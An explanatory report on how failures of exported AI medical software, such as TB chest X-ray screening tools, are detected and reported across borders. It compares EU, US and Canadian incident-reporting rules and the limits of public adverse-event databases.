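# Cross-border post-deployment surveillance of exported AI systems

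## How AI products cross borders and who watches them afterwards

Cross-border post-deployment surveillance is the collection of evidence about how a product performs outside its developer's country, and the action that developers and regulators take in response. Most experience of it comes from medical devices, a legal category that includes software. One large example is AI that looks for signs of tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays. According to the Stop TB Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, one project in seven countries used it to screen over 430,000 people between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, and found almost 14,000 with TB. People who see such software fail may live in a different country, under different laws, from those who could repair it.

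### Approval before sale, surveillance after it

A regulator, or a certification body it authorises, grants approval to sell a product for a stated use, based on test evidence from the developer. Countries that are still building such a system can follow a model framework from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2017), which separates controls before sale, at the moment of sale and after sale. Controls at the moment of sale include import controls and a list of the devices on the market. Controls after sale include failure reporting, safety alerts to users and a procedure for withdrawing unsafe devices. WHO puts all of these at the basic level and oversight of clinical trials at a later, expanded level, so a country should be able to receive failure reports before it can supervise trials.

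Trials before sale never remove all the risk. WHO's *Guidance for post-market surveillance and market surveillance of medical devices* (2020), which covers AI software, attributes the remaining risk to variation in the product, the surroundings and people involved in its use, and unforeseen failures or misuse. Post-deployment surveillance includes both the developer's work, which WHO calls "post-market surveillance", and the regulator's, which it calls "market surveillance".

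Vigilance, the urgent part of surveillance, means reporting, assessing and correcting serious incidents. Laws define "serious incident" differently. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a failure is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, or if it posed a serious threat to public health. *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), published by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national governments, lists misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as examples of indirect harm. Developers must report indirect harm when the outcome was, or could have been, that serious. This requirement is especially important for software, which is more likely to cause indirect harm than direct harm according to the UK regulator's guidance, as reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

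The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines a serious incident differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* counts an incident as serious only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, so its wording leaves out near misses. But it covers a broader range of harms, including serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. If the software misses a TB case and a nurse happens to catch it the next morning, the miss could be a serious incident under device law but not under the AI Act.

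A corrective action is any step to reduce a risk found while a product is in use, such as a recall, a software update, a warning to users, or a withdrawal from sale. For diagnostic products, WHO includes retesting affected patients and reviewing earlier results. With X-ray software, that could mean re-reading thousands of old images.

### An invented example

Suppose a company in country A develops software that reads chest X-rays for TB. It gives each image a score from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores above a cut-off gets a laboratory test. A's regulator approves the software based on trials in A's city hospitals, where it flagged 90 of every 100 people with TB. Country B has a great deal of TB and few radiologists. B's regulator accepts the product largely because A's regulator approved it, and the health ministry installs it in rural clinics with A's cut-off unchanged. These clinics use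 portable X-ray machines, and more of their patients also have HIV. The software flags only 70 of every 100 people with TB there.

The company is the developer ("manufacturer" in device law, "provider" in the AI Act). The clinics and the ministry are deployers, the AI Act's word for those who use a system under their own authority. A's regulator is the home regulator and B's is the importing regulator. A local representative stands between the company and the clinics, and is the person or firm in B legally answerable for a foreign product. Device law divides this role among an authorised representative with a written mandate from the developer, an importer who first brings the product in, and distributors who sell it on, though one small firm may do all three jobs.

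B's regulator has also practised reliance, which means giving significant weight to another authority's assessment. *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from IMDRF, the forum where device regulators coordinate their rules, defines reliance so that the relying authority stays "independent, responsible and accountable" for its decision. B's officials are therefore responsible for their decision on a product whose trials took place in hospitals unlike B's clinics.

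Each part of the example has a real counterpart. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO has recommended software of this kind for TB screening since 2021, based on evidence about three products, all of which have since been released in new versions. WHO (2025) conditionally recommends that the software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over, in which case no radiologist checks the image after the software does. Accuracy also varies with the setting. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) introduced a Dutch product in a poor district of Manila. Their paper, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, starts from earlier findings that performance differs between products, between versions of one product, between places and between groups such as people with HIV. Surveillance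 may therefore supply the first evidence about B's clinics, even though A's trials were sound evidence about A's hospitals.

### The path of a warning

Everyone who could act on the failure in B will learn of it only if a report passes from a clinic to the local representative, then to the developer, to B's regulator, to A's regulator and to other countries that import the software. The report can stop at any of these points.

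Surveillance is hardest to start from the clinic, because missed cases leave no trace there. In Manila, people gave a sputum sample if they scored above the cut-off or had symptoms. Anyone with a low score and no symptoms went home untested, and in the Philippines' 2016 national survey, 26% of people with TB had no symptoms. Researchers face the same problem. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study of screening in Uganda, reports that confirmatory tests are scarce among people with low scores, which makes it harder to estimate accuracy.

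In the invented example, a nurse in B would see little sign that the software misses more cases there than in A. A clinic that screens 1,000 people a year, 20 of them with TB, would miss six cases at B's rate, compared with two at A's. The four extra patients would turn up months later, perhaps at another hospital, and each would look like an ordinary test error. Across 50 such clinics, the extra misses would come to 200 a year, but only someone who combines follow-up test results from all the clinics would find them.

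A nurse who does suspect the software has no official responsibility for surveillance, as WHO acknowledges, and primary care staff may be short of time and have other priorities. A useful report also takes care to prepare, since it should include the software version, screenshots and, if possible, log files. Reporting rates can vary for reasons that have little to do with how often products fail. WHO's *Post-market and market surveillance of medical devices including IVDs* (2022) reports that of 194 incidents that reached WHO in 2021–2022, 28.2% concerned HIV and 4.3% malaria. (IVDs are tests on blood and other samples.) Yet manufacturers sold 419 million rapid malaria tests in 2020, compared with 190 million for HIV. Malaria tests may be better, or HIV programmes may check theirs more closely, but it's impossible to tell which from the counts.

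The report next goes to the local representative. WHO expects representatives, importers and distributors to forward users' reports to the developer immediately, translating them where necessary, under agreements that the developer should have signed with them. A report can stop here because the firm has nobody who understands the software, its contract has lapsed, or it is reluctant to pass on bad news about something it sells.

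The developer must decide whether the report describes a failure at all. MDCG ties "malfunction" to performance below what the manufacturer intended, so software intended to catch 90 cases in 100 can miss ten without malfunctioning. WHO advises programmes to adjust the cut-off to local conditions, so the developer could also reply, perhaps rightly, that B's clinics should have lowered theirs. But a lower cut-off sends more people for laboratory tests. In Manila the laboratories could take 30 referrals a day from up to 87 people screened, and Carnimeo and colleagues raised the cut-off from 25 to 28, and later to 32, partly to stay within that limit. EU device law requires a developer that remains unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it.

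Much depends on this one company. Manufacturers reported 70.9% of those 194 incidents. Nobody determined the root cause in 65.6% of the incidents, and 28.7% led to corrective action. The figures are not specific to AI, but X-ray software is unlikely to be easier to investigate from another continent while the images are still in B.

B's regulator may receive a report from the developer or directly from a clinic. If it comes from a clinic, WHO wants the regulator to forward it to the developer, copy the local firm, and try at least three times to reach the clinic if details are missing. Some regulators have neither the staff nor the legal mandate for this work, and WHO suggests that they at least appoint a contact person.

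A's regulator has the most complete file on the software but perhaps the least reason to suspect it, since hospitals in A see nothing wrong. It will learn of the problem if the developer reports it or B's regulator passes it on. Device regulators have a form for such messages, the National Competent Authority Report (NCAR). WHO says only that regulators "may consider" using these exchanges to share information that points to a serious public health threat or may affect other countries, and that they may ask for a confidentiality agreement first.

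A regulator in country C, another importer, that receives the warning must work out whether C's clinics use the same software, and the product's name may not help. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that a product or its manufacturer may have different names in different jurisdictions, and that most regulators' databases do not mark which devices contain AI. Once the regulator has identified the product, it needs sales records good enough to find the clinics that use it.

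One shortcut is for a developer to write to every regulator at once. WHO advises developers to report a corrective action in each affected country, though only "if required by national legislation". A developer can also look for problems itself instead of waiting for complaints, for instance by following up a sample of patients in B. It would have to pay for this, but it would not depend on the clinics to report problems.

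### Noticing, passing on and having to act

Surveillance raises three separate questions that discussions often treat as one: whether anyone notices a failure, whether that information is passed on, and whether anyone who receives it must act. A country can do well on one and badly on the others.

If B's clinics never test people with low scores, the failure goes unnoticed, and regulators would have no evidence of it to share even if they exchanged information perfectly. The remedy is for clinics to do follow-up tests on a sample of the people the software cleared, which costs money.

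A good local team may also notice that the cut-off does not suit its patients and change it, which helps those patients, but not tell anyone else. The Manila adjustments were planned tuning rather than a failure, but they give an idea of how long it can take for others to learn of a change. The team made its last change in July 2023, and its account came out in August 2026. Common report forms, translation and agreements between regulators can shorten that delay.

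Legal duties to act vary along the path. EU device law requires the developer to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. The nurse in B has no official responsibility under WHO's scheme, and C's regulator may receive a warning without any rule on what to do next. If A's regulator restricts the software after reading B's reports, B's approval stands until B's regulator changes it, because the approval relied on A's but was B's own decision.

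All this assumes that somebody approved the product, but much of the AI that crosses borders, including chatbots, reaches users through a website or an app without a regulator approving it first. The path then has no obvious starting point, because a person who asks a chatbot at home about a persistent cough is not a deployer under the AI Act. The Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

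## Which failures abroad a developer must report

After a regulator approves a product, the law usually requires someone to report its failures, but most reporting laws cover only failures in the regulator's own country. In the invented TB example, the developer could learn of dozens of missed cases in country B and not have to report any of them to its own regulator.

Reporting duties differ across the four sets of rules compared here. Article 73 of the AI Act and Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation apply in the EU. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers medical devices. Canada's Medical Devices Regulations are the example from an importing country outside the EU and the United States. Days in the table are calendar days unless marked otherwise.

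| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Does an event abroad count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system, or the deployer if it cannot reach the developer | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Developer | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Not the event itself. A corrective action abroad counts if the device is also sold in the EU and the reason is not limited to the device sold abroad |
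| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Developer, importer, and hospitals and similar facilities | FDA; facilities report serious injuries to the developer and deaths to both | 30 days for developers and importers; 5 working days if a developer must act urgently to protect public health; 10 working days for facilities | Yes, if the developer sells the same or a similar device in the US |
| Canada, Medical Devices Regulations | Developer, importer and hospitals | Health Canada | 10 days for a death or serious deterioration in health; 30 if a recurrence could cause one; 30 for hospitals | Not the event itself. Licence holders and importers have 72 hours to pass on serious risks and recalls announced in listed foreign jurisdictions |

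### The AI Act's reporting duty

Article 73 applies to developers of "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if the product must be assessed by an outside body.

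The developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets a normal limit of 15 days after the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A developer that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

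Deployers also have a duty to inform the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the developer's duties.

All this applies to incidents inside the EU. The Act binds foreign developers that sell there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but they must report to the member state where the incident occurred, and B is not a member state. If the developer does not know the location, the Commission's draft substitutes the deployer's business address, which does not identify a member state when the deployer is also in B.

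Suppose a French company sells one recruitment system to employers in Lyon and in B, and the system starts to exclude applicants from one ethnic group in both places. The Commission's draft lists such exclusion as an example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights. Once Article 73 applies to the system, the company would have 15 days to report what happened in Lyon. It would not have to mention B, although evidence from there might show that the fault lies in the system and not in how one employer set it up.

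The two-day rule for a "widespread infringement" also counts only harm in EU member states, so harm in importing countries outside the EU does not count toward it. An infringement is widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or where the company is based, or in at least three at the same time. The Commission's draft adds that the infringement must also be a serious incident.

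Developers of medical devices have an even narrower duty: they must report under Article 73 only if an incident breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers harm to health. The Commission proposes to limit this category to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". A developer would therefore report an ordinary missed TB case in Spain only to the device regulator. If the software regularly missed cases in one ethnic group, the developer might have to report under both Article 73 and device law.

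Article 72, on monitoring, has no such geographical limit. It requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, so a good monitoring plan could include follow-up tests in B. The plan is part of the technical documentation that the developer keeps for the authorities. If a test in B went badly, the developer would have to consider whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, but Article 72 does not by itself require the developer to report the result to anyone.

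### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 72 and 73 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most duties of those systems' developers and deployers. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, which include medical devices.

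The Omnibus does not explicitly postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the two later dates for incident reporting.

Many products will remain exempt from Article 73 even then. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model in the EU before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. X-ray software that reached European private clinics in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, although device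 law would still apply to it.

The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. Developers whose high-risk systems run on their own general-purpose model, or form part of a very large online platform, will generally report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office must pass the information to the member state where the developer or its legal representative is based, which may not be the state where the harm occurred. Medical devices built on a developer's own model stay with national authorities. (Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents.)

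The Commission had apparently not finalized its guidance on Article 73 by early December 2026, although the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the draft to 26 September 2025 and invites comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. A Latvijas Banka page written after the Omnibus still lists the document as a draft.

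The draft is incomplete and partly out of date. It has a bracketed ellipsis in place of an example for medical devices, and its entry on the Commission's role is a single line that mentions an "Alert System" without explaining it. It still lists machinery under Article 73, although the Omnibus has since moved machinery to its own law, where the Commission must add matching requirements by 2 August 2028. Vehicles and aircraft also have separate reporting rules.

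Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. It will include an optional template, where the original Act provided for a compulsory one.

### What device law adds

The AI Act's time limits closely follow those that already apply under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has the same geographical limit. The Commission's older vigilance guidelines (MEDDEV 2.12-1) stated explicitly that developers did not need to report an incident outside Europe unless it led to a corrective action relevant to Europe.

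Article 87 keeps that exception. A developer must report a corrective action in a third country if it also lawfully sells the device in the EU, unless the reason for the action is limited to the device sold in that country. It must report before it acts, except in an emergency. It sends the report to the member states where the action will take place and to the one where it has its registered office.

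This rule filters out local problems, but it also makes the duty to report depend on the judgement of the developer, which has the most to lose from a report. A company that warns B's clinics may have to tell European regulators why, but it has nothing to report if it decides that the clinics chose the wrong cut-off and so takes no corrective action.

Part 803 instead bases the duty to report on the event. A developer must report when it has information that reasonably suggests a device it markets may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) applies these rules to events in other countries if the developer sells the same or a similar device in the US. The word "similar" is useful for software, because the version in B may differ slightly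 from the American one.

But Part 803 applies only if the product is on the US market. TB screening software is sold mainly to countries with a lot of TB, and a company that sells only to those countries would not have to report failures to the FDA.

Canada requires incident reports only for events in Canada, but it also requires reports of certain decisions made abroad. Under section 61.2 of its regulations, the licence holder or importer must tell Health Canada within 72 hours about a serious health risk communicated by a foreign regulator, or about a recall, labelling change or suspended approval abroad. The rule covers only the regulators and jurisdictions on a list that Health Canada keeps, which includes the US.

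Regulators have good reasons not to require reports of foreign incidents. Health Canada cannot inspect a clinic in another country, and if every country required every report, a developer that sells in 60 countries would have to file each one 60 times. Regulators would then have to find the important reports among many duplicates. Yet a cluster of incidents in one country may be the first sign of a fault that affects every country using the system. If developers have to report foreign incidents only after a recall, other regulators learn of the fault only after someone else has understood it.

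### Who learns of the missed cases in B

Suppose B's national TB programme runs follow-up tests at ten of the clinics that use the software. It finds that the software missed 60 of 200 people with TB in a year. Based on the trials in A, the expected number was 20. Three of the 60 have died. The programme emails the developer on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer also sells the software in the EU, the US and Canada.

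B's regulator will hear by the date B's own law sets. If B used Canada's time limits, the deadline for reporting the deaths would be 11 March. If B has no reporting law, the regulator depends on the programme or the developer to tell it voluntarily.

The developer should report to the FDA by 31 March, 30 days after the email. If it concludes earlier that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it must report within five working days of reaching that conclusion. Of the three foreign regulators, only the FDA must receive a report because of the missed cases alone.

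European device regulators may receive no report. If the developer decides to lower the cut-off in B, it must assess whether the reason applies only to the product sold there. It might blame B's portable X-ray machines and conclude that the problem is local. That conclusion would be hard to defend if mobile screening teams in Europe used the same machines with the same software. But the developer makes this assessment first, and a regulator that has received no report has no reason to question it.

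The AI Act would not require anyone in the EU to be told about the failure. In March 2027, its high-risk rules will not yet apply to medical devices. Even after August 2028, the Act would not require this, because the harm was to health and occurred outside the EU.

Health Canada would not hear about the cluster directly either. If the FDA announced a recall on 1 May, the Canadian licence holder or importer would have 72 hours, until 4 May, to report it to Health Canada. That is about two months after the developer received the email. If the FDA took no action and nobody else in a listed jurisdiction announced a risk, the 72-hour rule would never apply.

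If A is the United States, its regulator, which approved the software, must receive a report of the three deaths by 31 March. If A is an EU country, its regulator may get no report, although it would have had one by 11 March if the deaths had occurred at home.

The gap widens when several importing countries count only domestic incidents. If B, C and D each had 60 missed cases, each regulator would see its own country's cluster and could attribute it to local machines or poor training, while only the developer would know about all three.

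### Why a missed diagnosis may never be reported

The example assumes that B's programme tested people whom the software had cleared. Without those tests, the records could look normal. At B's miss rate, the software would miss six of the 20 TB patients a clinic sees in a year. Suppose two of the six return to the same clinic and test positive. The clinic would then know of 16 people with TB, and the software would have missed two of them, or 12.5%. That is close to the 10% expected from A's trials.

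Even a known miss may not seem to be a failure, since no diagnostic product catches every case. European law gives this argument some support. Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, which covers X-ray software, excludes from reporting expected side-effects that the developer has documented and quantified. The EU's separate regulation for tests on blood and other samples explicitly does the same for "expected erroneous results". The Medical Device Regulation has no such wording, so it is less clear how a developer of X-ray software should treat an ordinary false negative.

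Both regulations also require trend reports. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, a developer must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious, or of expected side-effects, if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Article 88 sets no deadline in days for these reports. Trend reports suit diagnostic software better than reports on single patients do, but they work only if the developer has follow-up results from many people.

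The developer also cannot settle the matter by replying that B's clinics should have changed the cut-off. The EU definition of a device incident, which the European Commission quotes in its draft guidance, includes "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". If the instructions did not warn that portable machines might need a lower cut-off, the omission could itself be an incident. Canadian law has a similar provision on labelling and directions for use.

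Someone must still connect the missed diagnosis to the harm caused by the delay in treatment. The doctor who diagnoses a woman in B with advanced TB may not know that software cleared her X-ray eight months earlier.

The Commission's draft accepts this kind of indirect link as a cause under the AI Act. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. In one of its medical examples of indirect harm, a system analyses an image incorrectly and a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis as a result. In another, a system classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

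For the woman in B, the developer would have to ask whether a laboratory test would probably have found her TB, and whether earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. The answer may well be yes if she was otherwise healthy. The developer would find it harder to be sure about a patient who also had advanced HIV and died within weeks. The Commission would also exclude harm from wrong and unexpected use. B's clinics kept the product's default cut-off, as any developer could foresee, so that exclusion should not apply to them.

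These examples have limited practical effect because most software that reads medical images is a medical device, and Article 73 does not require reports of health harm from medical devices. They are still the Commission's clearest account of how it would trace harm from a wrong AI output through a doctor's decision. Device regulators could use the same reasoning, but the draft does not require them to.

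Part 803 sets a lower bar. A device has "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor in it, including through poor design, labelling or user error. If X-ray software cleared someone who then died of TB, its developer would find it difficult to argue that the software could not have been a factor. The developer need not report, however, if it has information that would lead a doctor or another person qualified to make a medical judgement to conclude that the device was not a factor.

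## What adverse-event databases show and miss about AI

If the TB software in the invented example is also sold in the United States, the developer reports the three deaths in B to the FDA. Until 2026 the FDA published such reports in MAUDE, its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* (2023), a review of methods for classifying incident reports by computer, describes MAUDE as the most widely used public database of its kind, with worldwide data. Researchers studying how AI devices fail have mostly started there. They look for adverse events, which in MAUDE are the deaths, injuries and malfunctions that Part 803 covers.

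### What 943 American reports contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* as the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices after approval. The FDA had listed about 950 such devices by August 2024. The researchers analysed 823 devices authorised from 2010 through 2023 and linked them to 943 adverse-event reports from the same period.

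That is little more than one report per device over 14 years, and the reports are unevenly spread. They fall under 20 product codes, the three-letter codes the FDA uses to group devices of one type. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patients' samples accounts for 319 reports and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app, for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. Its own breakdown does not support the 98% figure, since the four largest product codes hold only 82% of the reports.

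This does not show that the two products are bad. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers may be more diligent about reporting, and many of the Dario reports describe user error, such as a test with expired strips. A product with few reports may have a more serious fault. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, has only two reports, but both describe a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

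Many reports lack details that an investigator in another country would need. The event's location was blank or marked "no information" in all 943 reports. The date was missing from 32%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%. Babic and colleagues report that 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, although their counts work out to 65%. Reports on medical devices in general were more complete on all these points, though 90% of them also lacked a location. The developer cannot always fill the gaps. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that the user had not answered several attempts to make contact.

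The labels can mislead even when they are filled in. Of the 943 reports, 857 are labeled "malfunction", 84 "injury" and two "death". Both people who died used a Dario monitor, but nothing linked either death to the device. In an injury report from January 2019, a patient had serious chest pain after HeartFlow's heart analysis wrongly gave a negative result. HeartFlow traced the mistake to an analyst, not to its software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label here, which is debatable because Part 803 also covers user error. But it would be a mistake to count the report as a failure of the algorithm, and the database does not track how often a technician or analyst was at fault.

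A more basic problem is that many AI errors can't be seen in a single case. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may have worked perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but only someone who looks at all the results together can tell. A form designed for one patient and one event has no place to record this kind of error. Nor does it cover software that doctors ignore because they find it so unhelpful, since nobody has been hurt and nothing has broken.

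Babic and colleagues therefore propose that developers send the FDA an update every three months if they significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use changed. These updates would cover drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or surroundings that can make its outputs less accurate. Developers would also check whether the software treats similar patients alike and report how well it performs in different groups. The researchers also want labels that describe the patients on whom the developer trained and tested the software, and independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report.

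The quarterly updates would supply information that reports on single patients cannot. But developers can only report changes they know about, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. A company without staff in B may not know that its software now runs on portable X-ray machines there.

### Recalls and European safety notices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because the developer has decided to act. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Developers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation.

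The researchers also looked outside the United States, combining MAUDE with field safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries. Developers use these notices to tell users about a corrective action. The search matched 909 notices, of which 686 concerned the devices themselves rather than, for example, an accessory. Almost three-quarters of those 686 were duplicates, leaving 179 unique notices. Adding up the national lists would therefore greatly overstate the number of corrective actions.

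For MAUDE, Ren and colleagues counted devices with at least one report, not the reports themselves:

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Of these, recalled by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

MAUDE alone has reports on 52 of these devices. The European notices add another 25, increasing the number with a known problem by almost half. They also raise the number of recalled devices with a public report or notice from 14 to 21. The other 22 recalled devices, just over half, appear in neither source. Some may be listed under another name, since the researchers searched by product and manufacturer name.

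Ren and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic relates to the hazard of recall, which is roughly the chance of a recall at any given moment for a device not yet recalled. Devices with European notices alone had 4.3 times the hazard of devices in neither source, though the uncertainty is large (95% credible interval 1.0 to 13.1). A notice and a recall may also record the same corrective action. The study recorded whether a notice existed by August 2024, but not whether it came before the recall, so it cannot show that the FDA would have learned of these problems earlier by reading European notices.

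The kinds of problem are also relevant to exported products. Among recalled devices, the most common were problems with how people used the device (12 devices), how its software operated (11) and its output (10). Ren and colleagues suggest that problems of use may arise when conditions in hospitals differ from those in which the developer tested the device. Reports with "insufficient information" to classify the problem were another warning sign, as developers recalled nine of the 18 devices with such reports.

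The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% for devices with one, and 7.2% for devices whose public documents did not make clear whether a study existed. After adjustment for other characteristics, the recall hazard for this last group was only 1.4 times that of devices with a study, and the data are compatible with no difference. The paper's main conclusion, that devices lacking clinical evidence are recalled more often, is therefore plausible but rests on few cases.

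Ren and colleagues recommend a unified surveillance framework and studies that cover more jurisdictions. Their list of products came from the FDA, so it leaves out TB software sold in B but not in the United States. The number of products to watch is also growing quickly. HealthDay (2026) reports that the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices by early December 2025.

### Why researchers cannot simply search for AI

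Both studies depended on a list of AI devices that FDA staff compile by hand, and few other regulators have a similar list. Ong and colleagues found that most databases do not mark AI products, and they attribute this to the standard naming systems for medical devices. Neither the Global Medical Device Nomenclature, which several regulators use, nor its EU equivalent includes terms for AI. In many countries the manufacturer states whether a product contains AI, and it may have marketing reasons to say yes. The FDA list's threshold for inclusion is also unclear, and Ong and colleagues doubted whether some of the products belonged on it.

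Without a code for AI, a regulator cannot search its database for last year's reports on AI products. Ong and colleagues had to start with products they already knew, look up their class codes, and screen every device with a similar code. They had to adapt the search to each database. Automated language tools were not accurate enough at the time to replace reading by hand.

A product's name may differ between countries or change between the publication of a trial and approval. The UK's public register does not give device names. Even if a researcher identifies the right product, the record may not show which version of the software was involved. Approvals, incident reports and recalls are usually in separate databases, each with its own terms.

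Some of the databases restrict public access. When Ong and colleagues reviewed 20 of them in May 2025, China and India did not let the public see their incident reports, and Singapore limited access to manufacturers and health professionals. New Zealand published recalls but not incidents. Regulators may still exchange reports privately, but a hospital in B that wants to check a product before buying it, or a researcher who wants to compare countries, can use only what is public.

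Ong and colleagues examined databases but did not count reports, so their paper cannot show how concentrated AI failures are. A separate systematic review of incidents in the EU, Australia and the United States might have shown this, but they cite only its protocol, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024). The review was due to be completed by August 2024, but its results had apparently not been published by early December 2026, so it provides no evidence on how many reports there are, which products dominate or which fields are missing. Kale and colleagues predicted that they would find especially few reports of indirect harm. If they are right, missed diagnoses like those in B will be among the events that the databases record least well.

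Ong and colleagues want regulators to fix these defects by adding AI terms to the naming systems, using the same device identifiers across borders, and publishing a minimum set of data on every approved device. Regulators could then connect their databases, with each keeping its own records but sharing standardised information on products, updates and incidents. Software could eventually search the connected records for signs of problems almost as soon as they arrive. Ong and colleagues describe these as desirable features and do not expect them soon, partly because regulators in many countries have stronger incentives to speed up market access than to collect data afterwards.

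### New databases in the EU and the United States

The EU has been building a shared device database, EUDAMED, with six modules. A Commission decision published on 27 November 2025 started the transition to mandatory use (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Four modules, covering companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance by national authorities, became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to the Irish regulator, the HPRA.

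The vigilance module, which will hold incident reports and corrective actions, was still pending in June 2026, according to RegDesk, a regulatory information company. Until the module is in use, each member state keeps its own incident database, so a fault that appears once in Spain and once in Poland produces one report in each country's system.

Use becomes mandatory six months after the European Commission publishes an official notice, which must follow an independent audit. Kemp, writing in the newsletter of BIVDA, a British trade association for diagnostics companies, expected the audit to run until the third quarter of 2026 and mandatory use to start in the first quarter of 2027. Another BIVDA article cites a Commission timeline that gives the second quarter of 2027, with no voluntary period beforehand. To meet that date, the Commission would have to publish its notice by the end of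 December 2026.

Old software versions may not appear in EUDAMED. Osborne Clarke explains that developers need not register a device there if they have no units left to sell after 28 May 2026. Once the vigilance module is mandatory, however, they must register such a device before reporting an incident that involves it. Access to the database is also unsettled. In August 2026, RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported, a trade group asked European authorities to open it to notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices in the EU. The group argued that these bodies need access to focus their oversight on the riskiest products.

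The US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026. It combines reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products, and the FDA planned to move MAUDE into it in May. Chen (2026), a trade guide from early June, describes AEMS as the main public source of device reports. The FDA says the system has better analytics and includes AI tools that redact and digitise reports.

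These features should make reports easier to find, but they do little to fill in what the reports leave out. If a developer leaves the event's location blank, for example, it will also be blank in the new system. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the launch of AEMS does not change the requirements for submitting device reports.

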